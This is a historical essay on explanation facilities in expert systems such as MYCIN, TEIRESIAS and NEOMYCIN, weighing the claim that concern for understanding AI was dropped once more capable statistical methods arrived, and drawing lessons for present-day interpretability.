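# Explanation research in the expert-system era, its decline, and its lessons for AI safety

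## Expert systems and the claim that safety concerns were dropped

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by reasoning over knowledge collected from human experts. Researchers began building them in the mid-1960s, companies bought them in large numbers in the 1980s, and the name had mostly gone out of use by the end of the 1990s. Many had an explanation facility, which answered users' questions about the system's reasoning or knowledge. For example, a doctor using MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised on infections, could ask why it had requested a particular fact.

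The most capable AI systems today learn their behaviour from data, instead of following hand-written rules as earlier expert systems did. A gloomy reading of this history is that people cared about understanding their machines while the machines were weak, then stopped caring when better ones came along. Whether that is accurate depends on what expert systems could explain and why their builders wanted the explanations.

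### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

*A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert system as having three parts: a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules, a program called the inference engine that applies them, and a user interface. Builders kept the knowledge base separate from the engine so that an expert could read or change a rule without touching the engine, and so that one engine could serve several fields.

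Suppose a shop that sells garden pumps wants a program to deal with complaints. Its knowledge base might hold four rules:

- Rule 1: if the pump hums and no water comes out, then the impeller (the small wheel that pushes the water) is jammed.
- Rule 2: if the pump is silent and the socket has power, then the motor is dead.
- Rule 3: if the impeller is jammed, then advise the customer to unplug the pump and clear the impeller.
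- Rule 4: if the motor is dead, then advise the customer to replace the pump.

Many expert systems worked by backward chaining, which means working from a goal to the facts it needs. Here the goal is a piece of advice. The engine looks for a rule that ends in advice and comes to Rule 3, which needs a jammed impeller. Nobody has told the program about the impeller, so "is it jammed?" becomes the new goal, and Rule 1 can settle it. Rule 1 needs to know whether the pump hums. No rule concludes that, so the program puts the question to the customer. If the pump hums and gives no water, Rule 1 applies, then Rule 3, and the advice appears on the screen. If the pump is silent, Rule 1 fails and the engine tries Rule 4 in the same way. (Forward chaining runs in the other direction, from the known facts to whatever follows from them.)

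### What there is to explain

The customer may ask how the program decided that the impeller was jammed. The engine can replay a rule trace, which is a record of the rules it tried and applied in this case. The trace would show that Rule 1 applied because the pump hums and no water comes out. A rule trace is easy to produce, and it is a faithful explanation because it reports what produced the output.

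The shop's manager might ask a question that isn't about a particular customer, such as which faults the program can recognise when no water comes out. A search of the knowledge base would show that it has no rule about a kinked hose, so the program will never diagnose one, even if every trace it prints is correct. Writers on today's systems similarly distinguish local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern how the whole system works (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*). Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that local explanations do not carry the same information as global ones. A user needs some general picture of the system to predict what it will do next.

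The program's strategy, such as why it asks about humming before it asks about the socket, is another separate matter. In this example, the only reason is that Rule 3 comes before Rule 4 in the file. A repairer might have a good reason for the same order (testing a socket takes a tool and listening doesn't), but no rule contains that reason, so a rule trace cannot report it. The same is true of a rule's justification, the underlying reason why it is sound. Rule 3 has the customer unplug the pump first because a freed impeller can start spinning with fingers in it, but the program contains only the instruction.

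The literature uses "why" and "how" inconsistently. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, adopt a scheme in which a "why" explanation gives the justification for a conclusion and a "how" explanation gives the trace. But Confalonieri and colleagues report that in MYCIN, the "why" command took the user up the chain of rules towards the goal, and "how" took the user down it. So a system could answer "why" questions without containing any justifications.

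### From the 1970s to 2026

- **1970s.** Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan publish on MYCIN in 1975. Beaudouin and colleagues call explanation a vibrant research field already in this decade.
- **1983–1984.** William Swartout's XPLAIN and William Clancey's NEOMYCIN, two attempts to get beyond the plain rule trace.
- **Late 1980s.** A government-funded boom in expert systems collapses. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, counts two decades of slump from there.
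- **1991–1992.** Swartout and colleagues publish the Explainable Expert Systems framework, the product of a DARPA programme. Michael Wick and William Thompson publish REX, which builds its explanations separately from the reasoning.
- **Mid-1990s.** Researchers make the first attempts to open up neural networks for debugging, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021).
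- **Early 1990s to early 2010s.** The "Explainability Winter", as Mueller and colleagues name it.
- **2004.** Michael van Lent and colleagues introduce the term explainable AI (XAI) for software that accounts for the behaviour of characters in simulation games.
- **2016–2018.** DARPA issues a call for research on explaining learned models in 2016, a date that the French data regulator gives in CNIL's *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*. The four-year programme starts in 2017, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, takes effect in May 2018.
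- **2026.** The work goes on. In May Legge (2026) describes researchers at Stanford's business school who are developing tools to explain AI decisions in areas such as housing, hiring and healthcare.

### The claim and who makes it

The general claim is that people raise safety concerns about AI while it is weak and drop them once it works. Applied to expert systems, the claim is that builders in the 1970s worked to make their programs explain themselves. Then statistical methods, which estimate probabilities or fit models from data instead of applying hand-written rules, began to perform better, and the field dropped explanation because the results were good enough. If that is what happened, it is a bad sign for interpretability, the present-day effort to understand learned models by examining their internal workings.

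Nobody seems to have made exactly this claim in print. The closest statement about explanation is a two-sentence passage in a survey of computer security, *XAI for Cybersecurity*. In it, Srivastava, Jhaveri and colleagues (2022) write that work on explaining expert systems slowed noticeably after the great gains in machine learning, and that research then turned to predictive power and sidelined explanation. They give the same causal account as the claim, but they offer no dates or evidence for it and do not describe the lost work as safety work.

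The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made a narrower and better argued charge. In a passage quoted in The Next Web (2020), Rudin writes that many researchers gave up trying to build interpretable models because they believed that greater accuracy always means less interpretability. Rudin adds that researchers now train in deep learning and never learn the alternative. Rudin is writing about recent learned models, though, and attributes the neglect to a belief about capability that may be false. According to the same article, interpretable methods can be equally accurate in many fields.

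The best-known claim that AI safety concerns in general were dropped comes from Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report Leike's complaint that safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products" over the preceding years. A commentary in Lawfare adds that OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing resources to the team, that Leike described the team as struggling for computing power, and that the company dissolved it almost as soon as Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left. The commentary concludes that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's account is testimony about one company from someone who had just quit over the matter, and it describes pressure to sell products. Leike himself was plainly still worried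 about safety, so "dropped" here means that the institution allegedly stopped supporting the work, not that its researchers lost concern.

*Diary of a Doomer*, a personal account of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, tells the story in a different order. It describes colleagues who dismissed the subject because they thought real AI was too far off, and it treats the view that AI is all hype as the present-day equivalent. By this account, people dismissed safety concerns because they did not believe in the capability, so coming to believe in it should have helped.

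Historians of explanation research mostly describe its decline without blaming anyone. Confalonieri and colleagues write that early notions of explainability "had subsided" together with expert systems after the mid-1980s. Chari and colleagues describe a shift in focus from tracing rules to interpreting learned models.

The claim therefore combines three separate assertions, about motive, what became of the work, and cause. Any of them could be false while the others are true. The answers may also differ between systems, so all three assertions need to be checked for each system.

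### Did builders want explanation for safety?

A safety concern here means a stated worry that a system people cannot understand may cause harm. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) says that the builders of expert systems needed explanations to develop and test the program and to win its users' trust. Neither reason, as stated, is a safety concern. Testing may well prevent harm, since a trace could expose a faulty rule in a medical program before it hurts a patient. But Mueller and colleagues point out that a system can raise trust by citing the eminent physicians who supplied its rules, without helping the user understand where it fails. An explanation facility built to win trust could therefore make a dangerous program easier to sell.

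A document from the time, such as a paper or a grant proposal, would support the claim if it named a harm and offered explanation as a way to prevent it. Documents that mention only debugging, teaching or acceptance by customers count against it. Later writers' accounts of the motives deserve little weight, because safety has become a standard reason for funding this research and is easy to attribute to researchers in the 1970s.

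Some evidence will not clearly show whether people wanted explanations for safety or to get systems adopted. In 1993 Gerald Peterson wrote that neural networks would not enter critical applications unless people were convinced of their reliability, and that this required understanding their inner workings. Beaudouin and colleagues quote the remark as still true in 2020. "Critical" implies that someone could get hurt, but Peterson's remark is a forecast about adoption, and it fits a commercial motive as well as a safety one. Where the motive was adoption alone, the later loss of explanation may be regrettable, but it is not an example of people dropping a safety concern.

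### Did the work stop, shrink or move?

Explanation research may have stopped, with new systems built without explanation facilities and researchers turning to other subjects. It may have shrunk, with fewer people continuing it. Or it may have moved, with the same aims and methods reappearing in another technology, perhaps under another name. Only the first two possibilities easily fit the claim that safety concerns were dropped, but the histories allow for all three. Mueller and colleagues, who coined the term "winter", also list explanation research from those same years on probabilistic reasoning, tutoring programs, software agents and case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one). They add that this research often reached conclusions similar to those of the later expert-system work.

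Counting papers on explanation can mislead in two ways. First, vocabulary changes. Preece and colleagues observe that neural network researchers now more often say "interpretability", so a search for "explanation" undercounts their work. Second, when people stop building expert systems, papers on explaining them will dwindle even if every remaining builder cares about explanation as much as before. A better measure is the proportion of advisory programs that could explain their advice, among those people went on building and using. The claim that safety concerns were dropped gains support if that proportion fell, and loses support if it held steady or if the same researchers were working on explanation in Bayesian networks a few years later.

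### Did better capability cause the change?

This question is ambiguous because "capabilities arrive" could refer to either of two events. The first is expert systems becoming commercially attractive in the early 1980s. On that reading, explanation should have suffered during the boom, as firms rushed products out. The second is statistical methods overtaking rules, in which case the damage should come later. But that shift was itself more than one event. Haigh, in another column for Communications of the ACM, stresses that neural networks did not at first drive AI's turn to probabilistic methods. A 1990 diagnosis program that calculates probabilities and a 2016 image classifier are therefore separate cases.

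Other possible causes also need to be ruled out. Mueller and colleagues connect the period of little explanation research to the decline of expert systems and to general scepticism about whether AI could make useful tools, which is close to the opposite of capability arriving. Preece and colleagues blame timing, since the stronger explanation methods came when the boom was effectively over and so saw little adoption. In Beaudouin and colleagues' account, causation runs the other way, because the difficulty of explaining neural networks held capability back by contributing to the decline of machine-learning research during the AI winters.

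The revival after 2016 also needs explaining, since it came soon after deep learning's greatest successes. Beaudouin and colleagues attribute it to developers who needed tools to explain their own networks' results, to the GDPR, and to industrial users with safety-critical products. A defender of the claim could fairly discount the GDPR, because a law that forces companies to give reasons shows little about what researchers would have done if left alone, but this objection does not apply to the developers.

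For the claim to hold, explanation work on some task must have declined after a better method for that task arrived. Testimony from people who say they gave up explanation for accuracy would strengthen it. The researchers Rudin describes would qualify even if the trade-off they believed in was imaginary. A decline that began before the better method existed, or that followed a loss of funding, would count against the claim, as would a gain in performance that brought more explanation research. The most telling evidence would come from a team that had to choose between two programs for the same job, one that people could read and one that was more accurate.

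## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS: answering questions by replaying rules

MYCIN's first explanations came from a debugging command. Edward Shortliffe was writing the program at Stanford, as a doctoral project, to advise doctors on bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). Doctors often have to choose antibiotics for these patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN worked from partial evidence and usually asked 50 or 60 questions in a session. It asked each question because a rule depended on the answer. To help find faults, Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which printed the rule behind the current question as code in Lisp, MYCIN's programming language.

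At the project's weekly meetings, the team saw that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question, so they wrote a translator. Translated rules were still the only explanation MYCIN could give when the first journal article on it appeared in 1973, as the builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of their later book on the project. They could not remember when anyone had first proposed making the reasoning visible, and they warn against treating explanation as a primary focus of the original plan. But in the book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, they write that they tried from the start to give doctors a view of the reasoning. Both accounts can be true if explanation was an early goal that became a research subject only later.

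An essay from MIT helped make explanation a research problem. In *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, Gorry (1973) reviewed a program that Gorry's group had built to diagnose acute kidney failure. It used decision analysis, which chooses an action by weighing the probability of each outcome against how good or bad it would be. The program made good decisions, but Gorry argued that the method suited only small, well-defined choices and could not be the sole basis of a program for kidney disease. The group was turning to AI techniques, and Gorry listed explanation among the main problems still to explore. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to give reasons in terms a physician could understand, and identify its steps and facts so that the expert could correct them.

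So the demand for explanation arose partly from dissatisfaction with a statistical program that worked. This complicates the account that statistical methods arrived later and pushed explanation aside. *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, a later retrospective, also places Gorry's rejection of flowcharts and probabilistic methods in the early 1970s, before the first generation of medical AI systems. But Gorry's main complaint was that decision analysis covered too few problems. In the passage on explanation that the Stanford group quotes, Gorry wants experts to be able to repair the program and doesn't mention danger to patients.

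The Stanford builders agreed with Gorry and thought RULE fell short of the standard in the essay. They also extended the argument from the experts who build a system to the doctors who would use it. Over the next two years Randall Davis, who had joined the project, renamed the RULE command WHY and let users repeat it to follow the reasoning up to the program's overall goal. He also added a second command, HOW, for following the reasoning down. Explanation was one of the two main topics of the second journal article, published in 1975.

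### How a rule becomes an English answer

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN used templates to translate its rules into English, which saved its builders the slow work of describing every rule by hand. The builders composed each rule from a library of 60 primitives, small functions such as SAME, which checks whether something has a given property, and CONCLUDE, which records a conclusion. Each primitive had an English template with blanks. The template for CONCLUDE has blanks for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of the rule. Rule 009 uses SAME twice and CONCLUDE once. Filling in their templates produces an English sentence: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*.

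The templates also let the program search its own rules. To find every rule that can identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it goes through its stored list of rules for the attribute "identity" and keeps those with *Neisseria* in the value blank.

An explanation of a particular case needs a record of that case as well. MYCIN kept this record in a history tree, which it built during the session. Each node represented a goal, such as finding the organism's identity. The node held the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, along with whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. MYCIN worked by backward chaining, so each fact that a rule still needed became a new goal one level down. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it.

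### A question about a hospital infection

In the session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program first states how it has interpreted the word, because "why" could mean several things and it cannot tell which one the doctor means. It then replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from those still open. The organism is known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

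The doctor types WHY again, which now means "why does the category matter?" MYCIN goes up one level and prints Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. The rule compares the organism with the members of its category and assigns a certainty factor of .9 to those that respond to air in the same way.

The doctor then goes down the tree. Every statement in the answers has a number, so the doctor can use HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). For the Gram stain, the answer to HOW 1.1 is that the doctor supplied this fact in response to question 11. A doctor who doubts a conclusion can repeat HOW to trace each condition back to another rule or to something a person typed.

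After the session a doctor could ask questions in ordinary English, which the program interpreted by matching the words against a dictionary of about 1,400 terms and the sentence against about 50 patterns. Scott and colleagues call this method crude but sufficient for such a specialised vocabulary. The program could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it retrieved Rule 033, the only rule that could have concluded streptococcus, and reported that the rule requires a round organism and the patient's was a rod. Besides these local explanations, MYCIN could give some global ones by describing general patterns in its knowledge base. For example, the rules for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* generally use the site of the culture, the Gram stain or the organism's shape.

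### Certainty factors

The .8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor. These numbers run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the factor on a rule states how much more strongly an expert would believe the conclusion on learning that the conditions hold. For positive evidence, *Major Lessons from This Work* relates it roughly to probability:

CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. If evidence raises a probability from 40% to 70%, the factor is .3/.6, or .5, meaning the evidence has removed half of the doubt.

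The same idea governs how two positive factors combine. Factors x and y give x + y(1 − x), because the second piece of evidence reduces only the doubt left by the first. Suppose two rules each support streptococcus at .1. The first leaves .9 of the doubt, the second removes a tenth of that, and the total is .1 + .09 = .19. MYCIN treated anything at .2 or below as too weak to pursue, so these two rules alone would not put streptococcus on the list of possible causes. Evidence against a conclusion counts negatively. In a variant of the hospital dialogue that Davis gives, one rule supports "facultative" at .8, another opposes it at .2, and the result is .6.

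The builders chose this scheme because they could not get enough separate numbers from their experts to fully calculate probabilities and the value of each outcome. They later judged their attempt to derive the scheme from probability theory to be flawed. The factors had combined how likely an organism was with how risky it would be to leave it untreated, and the builders came to see them as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. They had also set some factors with the .2 threshold in mind.

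That mixture made MYCIN's explanations harder to interpret. When MYCIN printed "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)", the explanation was faithful because it reported the number MYCIN had used. But a doctor would naturally read the phrase as describing only the evidence, and could not tell how much of the .8 reflected the danger of missing the disease.

### TEIRESIAS and the idea of a recap

Davis developed WHY and HOW as part of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which let a medical expert inspect MYCIN's reasoning and correct its rules. In *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, Davis says the commands assume that a recap of what a program did can explain its behaviour if it has the right level of detail. A chess program that reports that it "picked the best choice" explains very little, while a list of operations on the machine's registers would obscure the chess with pointless detail.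 For MYCIN, Davis took the application of one rule as the basic step. Experts had written the rules to record their own reasoning, so other doctors could be expected to understand them.

Davis did not expect the assumption to hold everywhere. Repeating the arithmetic used to analyze an electrical network would teach little physics. A diagnosis program based on Bayes' theorem, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, might be effective, but Davis found it hard to imagine what a doctor could learn by interrupting the calculation. So anyone who wanted explanations had to plan for them from the beginning and accept limits on how the program worked. Davis described this tension between explanation and choice of method well before neural networks became its standard example.

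Davis put accuracy ahead of comprehensibility, and both ahead of speed and ease of use. This meant resisting the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow, because an explanation that hid such behaviour would be useless for finding faults. As a result, some explanations were hard for ordinary users to understand. The first eight or nine questions of a session came from special start-up code, and a doctor who typed WHY at that point could be shown operations that made sense only to a programmer.

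In a worked example, Davis removed one rule from MYCIN and ran a full case. MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely organisms, and the expert objected to the second. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only because the organism's category was unknown. The expert asked HOW MYCIN had established that, and TEIRESIAS listed two rules that could have supplied the category but had failed. One of them required a hospital-acquired infection, which this patient did not have. The expert concluded that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, and began typing in a new rule. The example shows how a trace can lead from a wrong answer to a gap in the knowledge base, but because Davis had planted the fault, it does not measure how often experts found real ones.

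TEIRESIAS could also shorten an explanation. It measured the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, so a definition with a factor of 1 carried no information. The command WHY 4 covered four-tenths of the distance to the top of the tree in one answer. Davis conceded that the measure had no formal justification and ignored what the user already knew, so two rules with equal factors counted as equally informative even if the user already knew one of them.

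More fundamentally, TEIRESIAS could explain only what MYCIN did by applying rules. Much of the final choice of drugs, which had to cover the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects, was made by complicated Lisp code that the traces did not include. A doctor could therefore question the diagnosis in detail but not the choice of treatment. (William Clancey, another member of the group, later worked on putting that step into a form the explanation routines could use.) Rule writers also sometimes ordered a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would pursue certain facts first, but the program did not record where they had done this. Users could not ask why MYCIN needed a fact at that point, or why it had requested that fact instead of another.

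Davis also admitted that the system could not give the medical reason for a rule. Rule 050 links a particular type of organism in a hospital patient to *Pseudomonas* because certain bacteria are common in hospitals, but the knowledge base did not include that reason. Missing justifications like this became the starting point for NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN. MYCIN's builders later declined to publish its rules for doctors and students, partly because the rules left out so many of the underlying causes.

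### What the builders wanted explanation for

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five overlapping purposes for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users need to understand what the knowledge base contains to maintain it and use it well. Debugging matters because people build a knowledge base piece by piece and make mistakes along the way. Education matters because users who learn from a program are likely to come back to it. Acceptance depends on whether potential users and managers find the reasoning sensible in a few test cases, because they will then trust the program with new ones. Persuasion means convincing a user that a particular conclusion is correct.

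None of the five purposes is plainly about safety. Debugging comes closest in its effects, since a wrong rule in MYCIN could have led to a wrong prescription, but the builders justify it by how people construct knowledge bases and do not mention patients. They come closest to stating a safety concern under persuasion, where they write that physicians have "a moral and legal responsibility for the consequences of their actions" and so must understand why a program's recommendations are appropriate. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that a physician who does not understand the alternative causes and treatments may be legally negligent.

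These remarks imply that acting on unexamined advice could hurt someone. But the builders focus mainly on what a doctor needs to take responsibility for a decision, and they add that the doctor must sometimes "be persuaded". An explanation meant for safety would have to be just as good at helping a doctor reject bad advice. The book also appeared after the main work on MYCIN. Scott and colleagues opened their paper, first published in 1977, by arguing that experts and others will more readily accept a program that can explain itself. A later survey of physicians supported that view.

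The project also had a different safety aim. Its builders had found considerable evidence that physicians often chose the wrong antibiotics, and they hoped to show that a computer could make such errors fewer and less serious. Good advice would reduce the errors, and explanations would help persuade doctors to follow it. On this evidence, MYCIN's explanation facility was mainly meant to help get the system adopted and repaired, with the doctor's responsibility a real but secondary concern. It is therefore a weak example of a safety concern that researchers could later have dropped.

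### A good result and no patients

The team tested MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first two tests, each with 15 cases of bacteraemia. In both, specialists who knew they were judging a computer program approved of about 75% of its advice. The team did not know whether that was good, because nobody had measured how often experts approved of one another's advice, and there was some evidence that the judges were stricter with a machine than with a colleague.

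For the third test, the team hid the source of each prescription. Yu, Fagan and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* that a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases, a disease MYCIN also covered by then. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries used as MYCIN's input. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing that one of the ten prescribers was a computer.

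| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
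| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty average was 55.5%. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, which means that a program in this narrow field could be both readable and expert. The test did not include a statistical program, so it cannot show whether readability reduced accuracy. The raters saw only prescriptions, so the test did not evaluate MYCIN's explanations.

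No hospital used MYCIN routinely. Its builders had planned to try it on the wards but never did, and they stopped work on its knowledge of infections in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. Few physicians would type answers to 50 questions, some of which asked for results already stored on other computers in the same building. Physicians also could not enter the important facts at the start, but had to wait for the program to ask for them. MYCIN ran only on expensive research machines and covered too few diseases to be worth the cost. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the team found money only for its AI research, and by 1977 its medical collaborators were moving on. The builders admit that they had naively expected a demonstrated need and high performance to be enough. None of these reasons involves a rival program that performed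 better and explained less, so the end of MYCIN does not fit the claim that capability displaced explanation.

### The trace as a standard feature

MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored separately from the rest of the program, so its builders could remove it and keep the rest, which they called EMYCIN. EMYCIN was an early expert-system shell, a tool for building new expert systems by supplying new rules. It kept MYCIN's WHY and HOW explanations almost unchanged, and they worked for any rules written in the same form. People used EMYCIN for lung tests, blood-clotting disorders, electronics and tax advice, among other things. In a commentary on the MYCIN work, Wyatt credits EMYCIN's release with encouraging widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s, and says a thriving commercial sector followed.

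Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* reported in 1990 that almost all commercial shells had adopted MYCIN-style explanation, which answered "why", "how" and "what" questions. Tong was designing a similar facility for machine translation and gives no product names or figures, so this is an informed impression, not a survey. If it is right, it counts against the idea that firms discarded explanation once expert systems became attractive to buyers. However, firms kept to the version that took less work. According to Tong, most commercial shells explained the knowledge base itself only by displaying prewritten text attached to each rule.

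## NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN: the knowledge that rules leave out

In 1979 and 1980 the Stanford group held a series of seminars on questions that MYCIN had answered badly. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces the bad answers to three causes. MYCIN contained no justifications for its rules, as Davis had already admitted. It did not treat questions as part of a dialogue, so users had to spell out each one in full. It also misinterpreted questions. The group found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information the program had about the patient and what had come up earlier in the dialogue.

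The lack of justifications mattered most in teaching. A specialist usually recognises a rule and needs only a reminder, but a student has to take it on trust. William Clancey ran into this problem with GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to take medical students through cases. He had thought of GUIDON as a simple reuse of MYCIN's explanation facility, and was surprised by how little that facility could do for a student.

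### What one rule leaves out

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, went back through MYCIN's rules to find out what a student would need to know in order to understand them. Rule 535, which deals with meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain), shows most of the difficulties. In simplified form it has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
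2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, meaning that the laboratory has not seen an organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

The rule omits why alcoholism is relevant to meningitis. Alcoholics tend to breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry *Diplococcus* into the lungs, and it then travels through the blood to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defences. A doctor who knows this can judge whether the rule suits an unusual patient, but MYCIN stored only the link between alcoholism and meningitis.

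The fourth condition, which has nothing to do with bacteria, stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It works only because it comes before the fifth. If someone swapped the two, the rule would reach the same conclusions, but MYCIN would ask some absurd questions.

The first three conditions make MYCIN settle whether the patient has meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and only then which bacterium is responsible. A doctor would recognise this diagnostic strategy as working from the general to the specific, but MYCIN had no record of the strategy or of the family tree of diseases behind it. Clancey and Letsinger point out in *NEOMYCIN* that it did not even contain the fact that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium. The second condition also reflects a general policy of giving circumstantial evidence less weight once the laboratory has found something. MYCIN's developers had written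 that policy separately into 40 pairs of rules without ever stating it.

Some of the order in which MYCIN tried its rules had no medical reason. It tried them by number, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered the rules. It therefore considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroid treatment (Rule 543), and the only true explanation to give a student would have been that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

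### Why the reasons were hard to add

Adding a justification to each rule was difficult. Clancey found that physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed often had no answer, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they normally took. The intermediate reasoning is the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor does not need to repeat it. A system that copies expert behaviour will therefore lack justifications even if the copy is perfect.

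It is also unclear how much detail a justification needs. One MYCIN rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The justification is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Most people are content with this, although a chemist could ask how the drug binds to bone. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand, such as the idea that drugs should not cause unwanted changes to the body.

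But an explanation can satisfy people and still be false, which is a reason not to judge justifications only by whether listeners like them. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid.

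The strongest argument for including true justifications is that they show when to break a rule. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would stop it, a doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline protects their teeth can break the rule. Clancey's other example is a fungal meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. When cases appeared around San Francisco, newspapers reported that unusual winds had carried the organism there. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but a program that only checked where the patient had travelled could not.

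Clancey wrote a small program to show that a computer could produce causal justifications. It restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained how organisms got from the throat to the lungs and why the patient was vulnerable. The reader had to fill in the remaining steps from general medical knowledge.

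### NEOMYCIN: strategy as something to explain

NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and Reed Letsinger first described in 1981, was a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN for use in teaching. They took the strategy out of the medical rules and wrote it down separately as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Randall Davis had already given MYCIN some meta-rules, but these named particular diseases. Under one of them, MYCIN was to try rules about one group of bacteria before rules about another if the patient had a pelvic abscess, but the principle behind that order, to consider common causes first, was not written down anywhere.

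NEOMYCIN's meta-rules stated such principles without naming any disease. Under one meta-rule, if two diagnoses on the differential (a doctor's working list of possible diagnoses) differed in some feature of the disease process, such as its location or how it develops, the program should ask a question that separates them. To apply this rule to a patient, NEOMYCIN looked up the diseases and their features in a separate store of medical knowledge.

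Clancey and Letsinger ran a sample case on a stripped-down version of NEOMYCIN. The program had to determine whether a patient had leukaemia, which raises the risk of one fungal meningitis. It first asked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences. A "no" would have ruled out leukaemia and several other conditions at once. The user answered yes, so the program asked about the immune system next, and the user then mentioned leukaemia. MYCIN would have jumped between hypotheses in the order of its rules.

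Because NEOMYCIN stored its strategy as rules, it could include the strategy in its answers. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares the two programs. When MYCIN asked whether a patient lived in crowded conditions and the user typed WHY, it printed a rule linking crowding to one species of bacterium. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had recently been in hospital and the user typed WHY, it answered that it was reviewing the patient's general medical history to round out the diagnosis, and that some useful general questions remained. NEOMYCIN's answer tells a student how to conduct an examination, which MYCIN's does not, but it doesn't explain what a hospital stay has to do with the illness.

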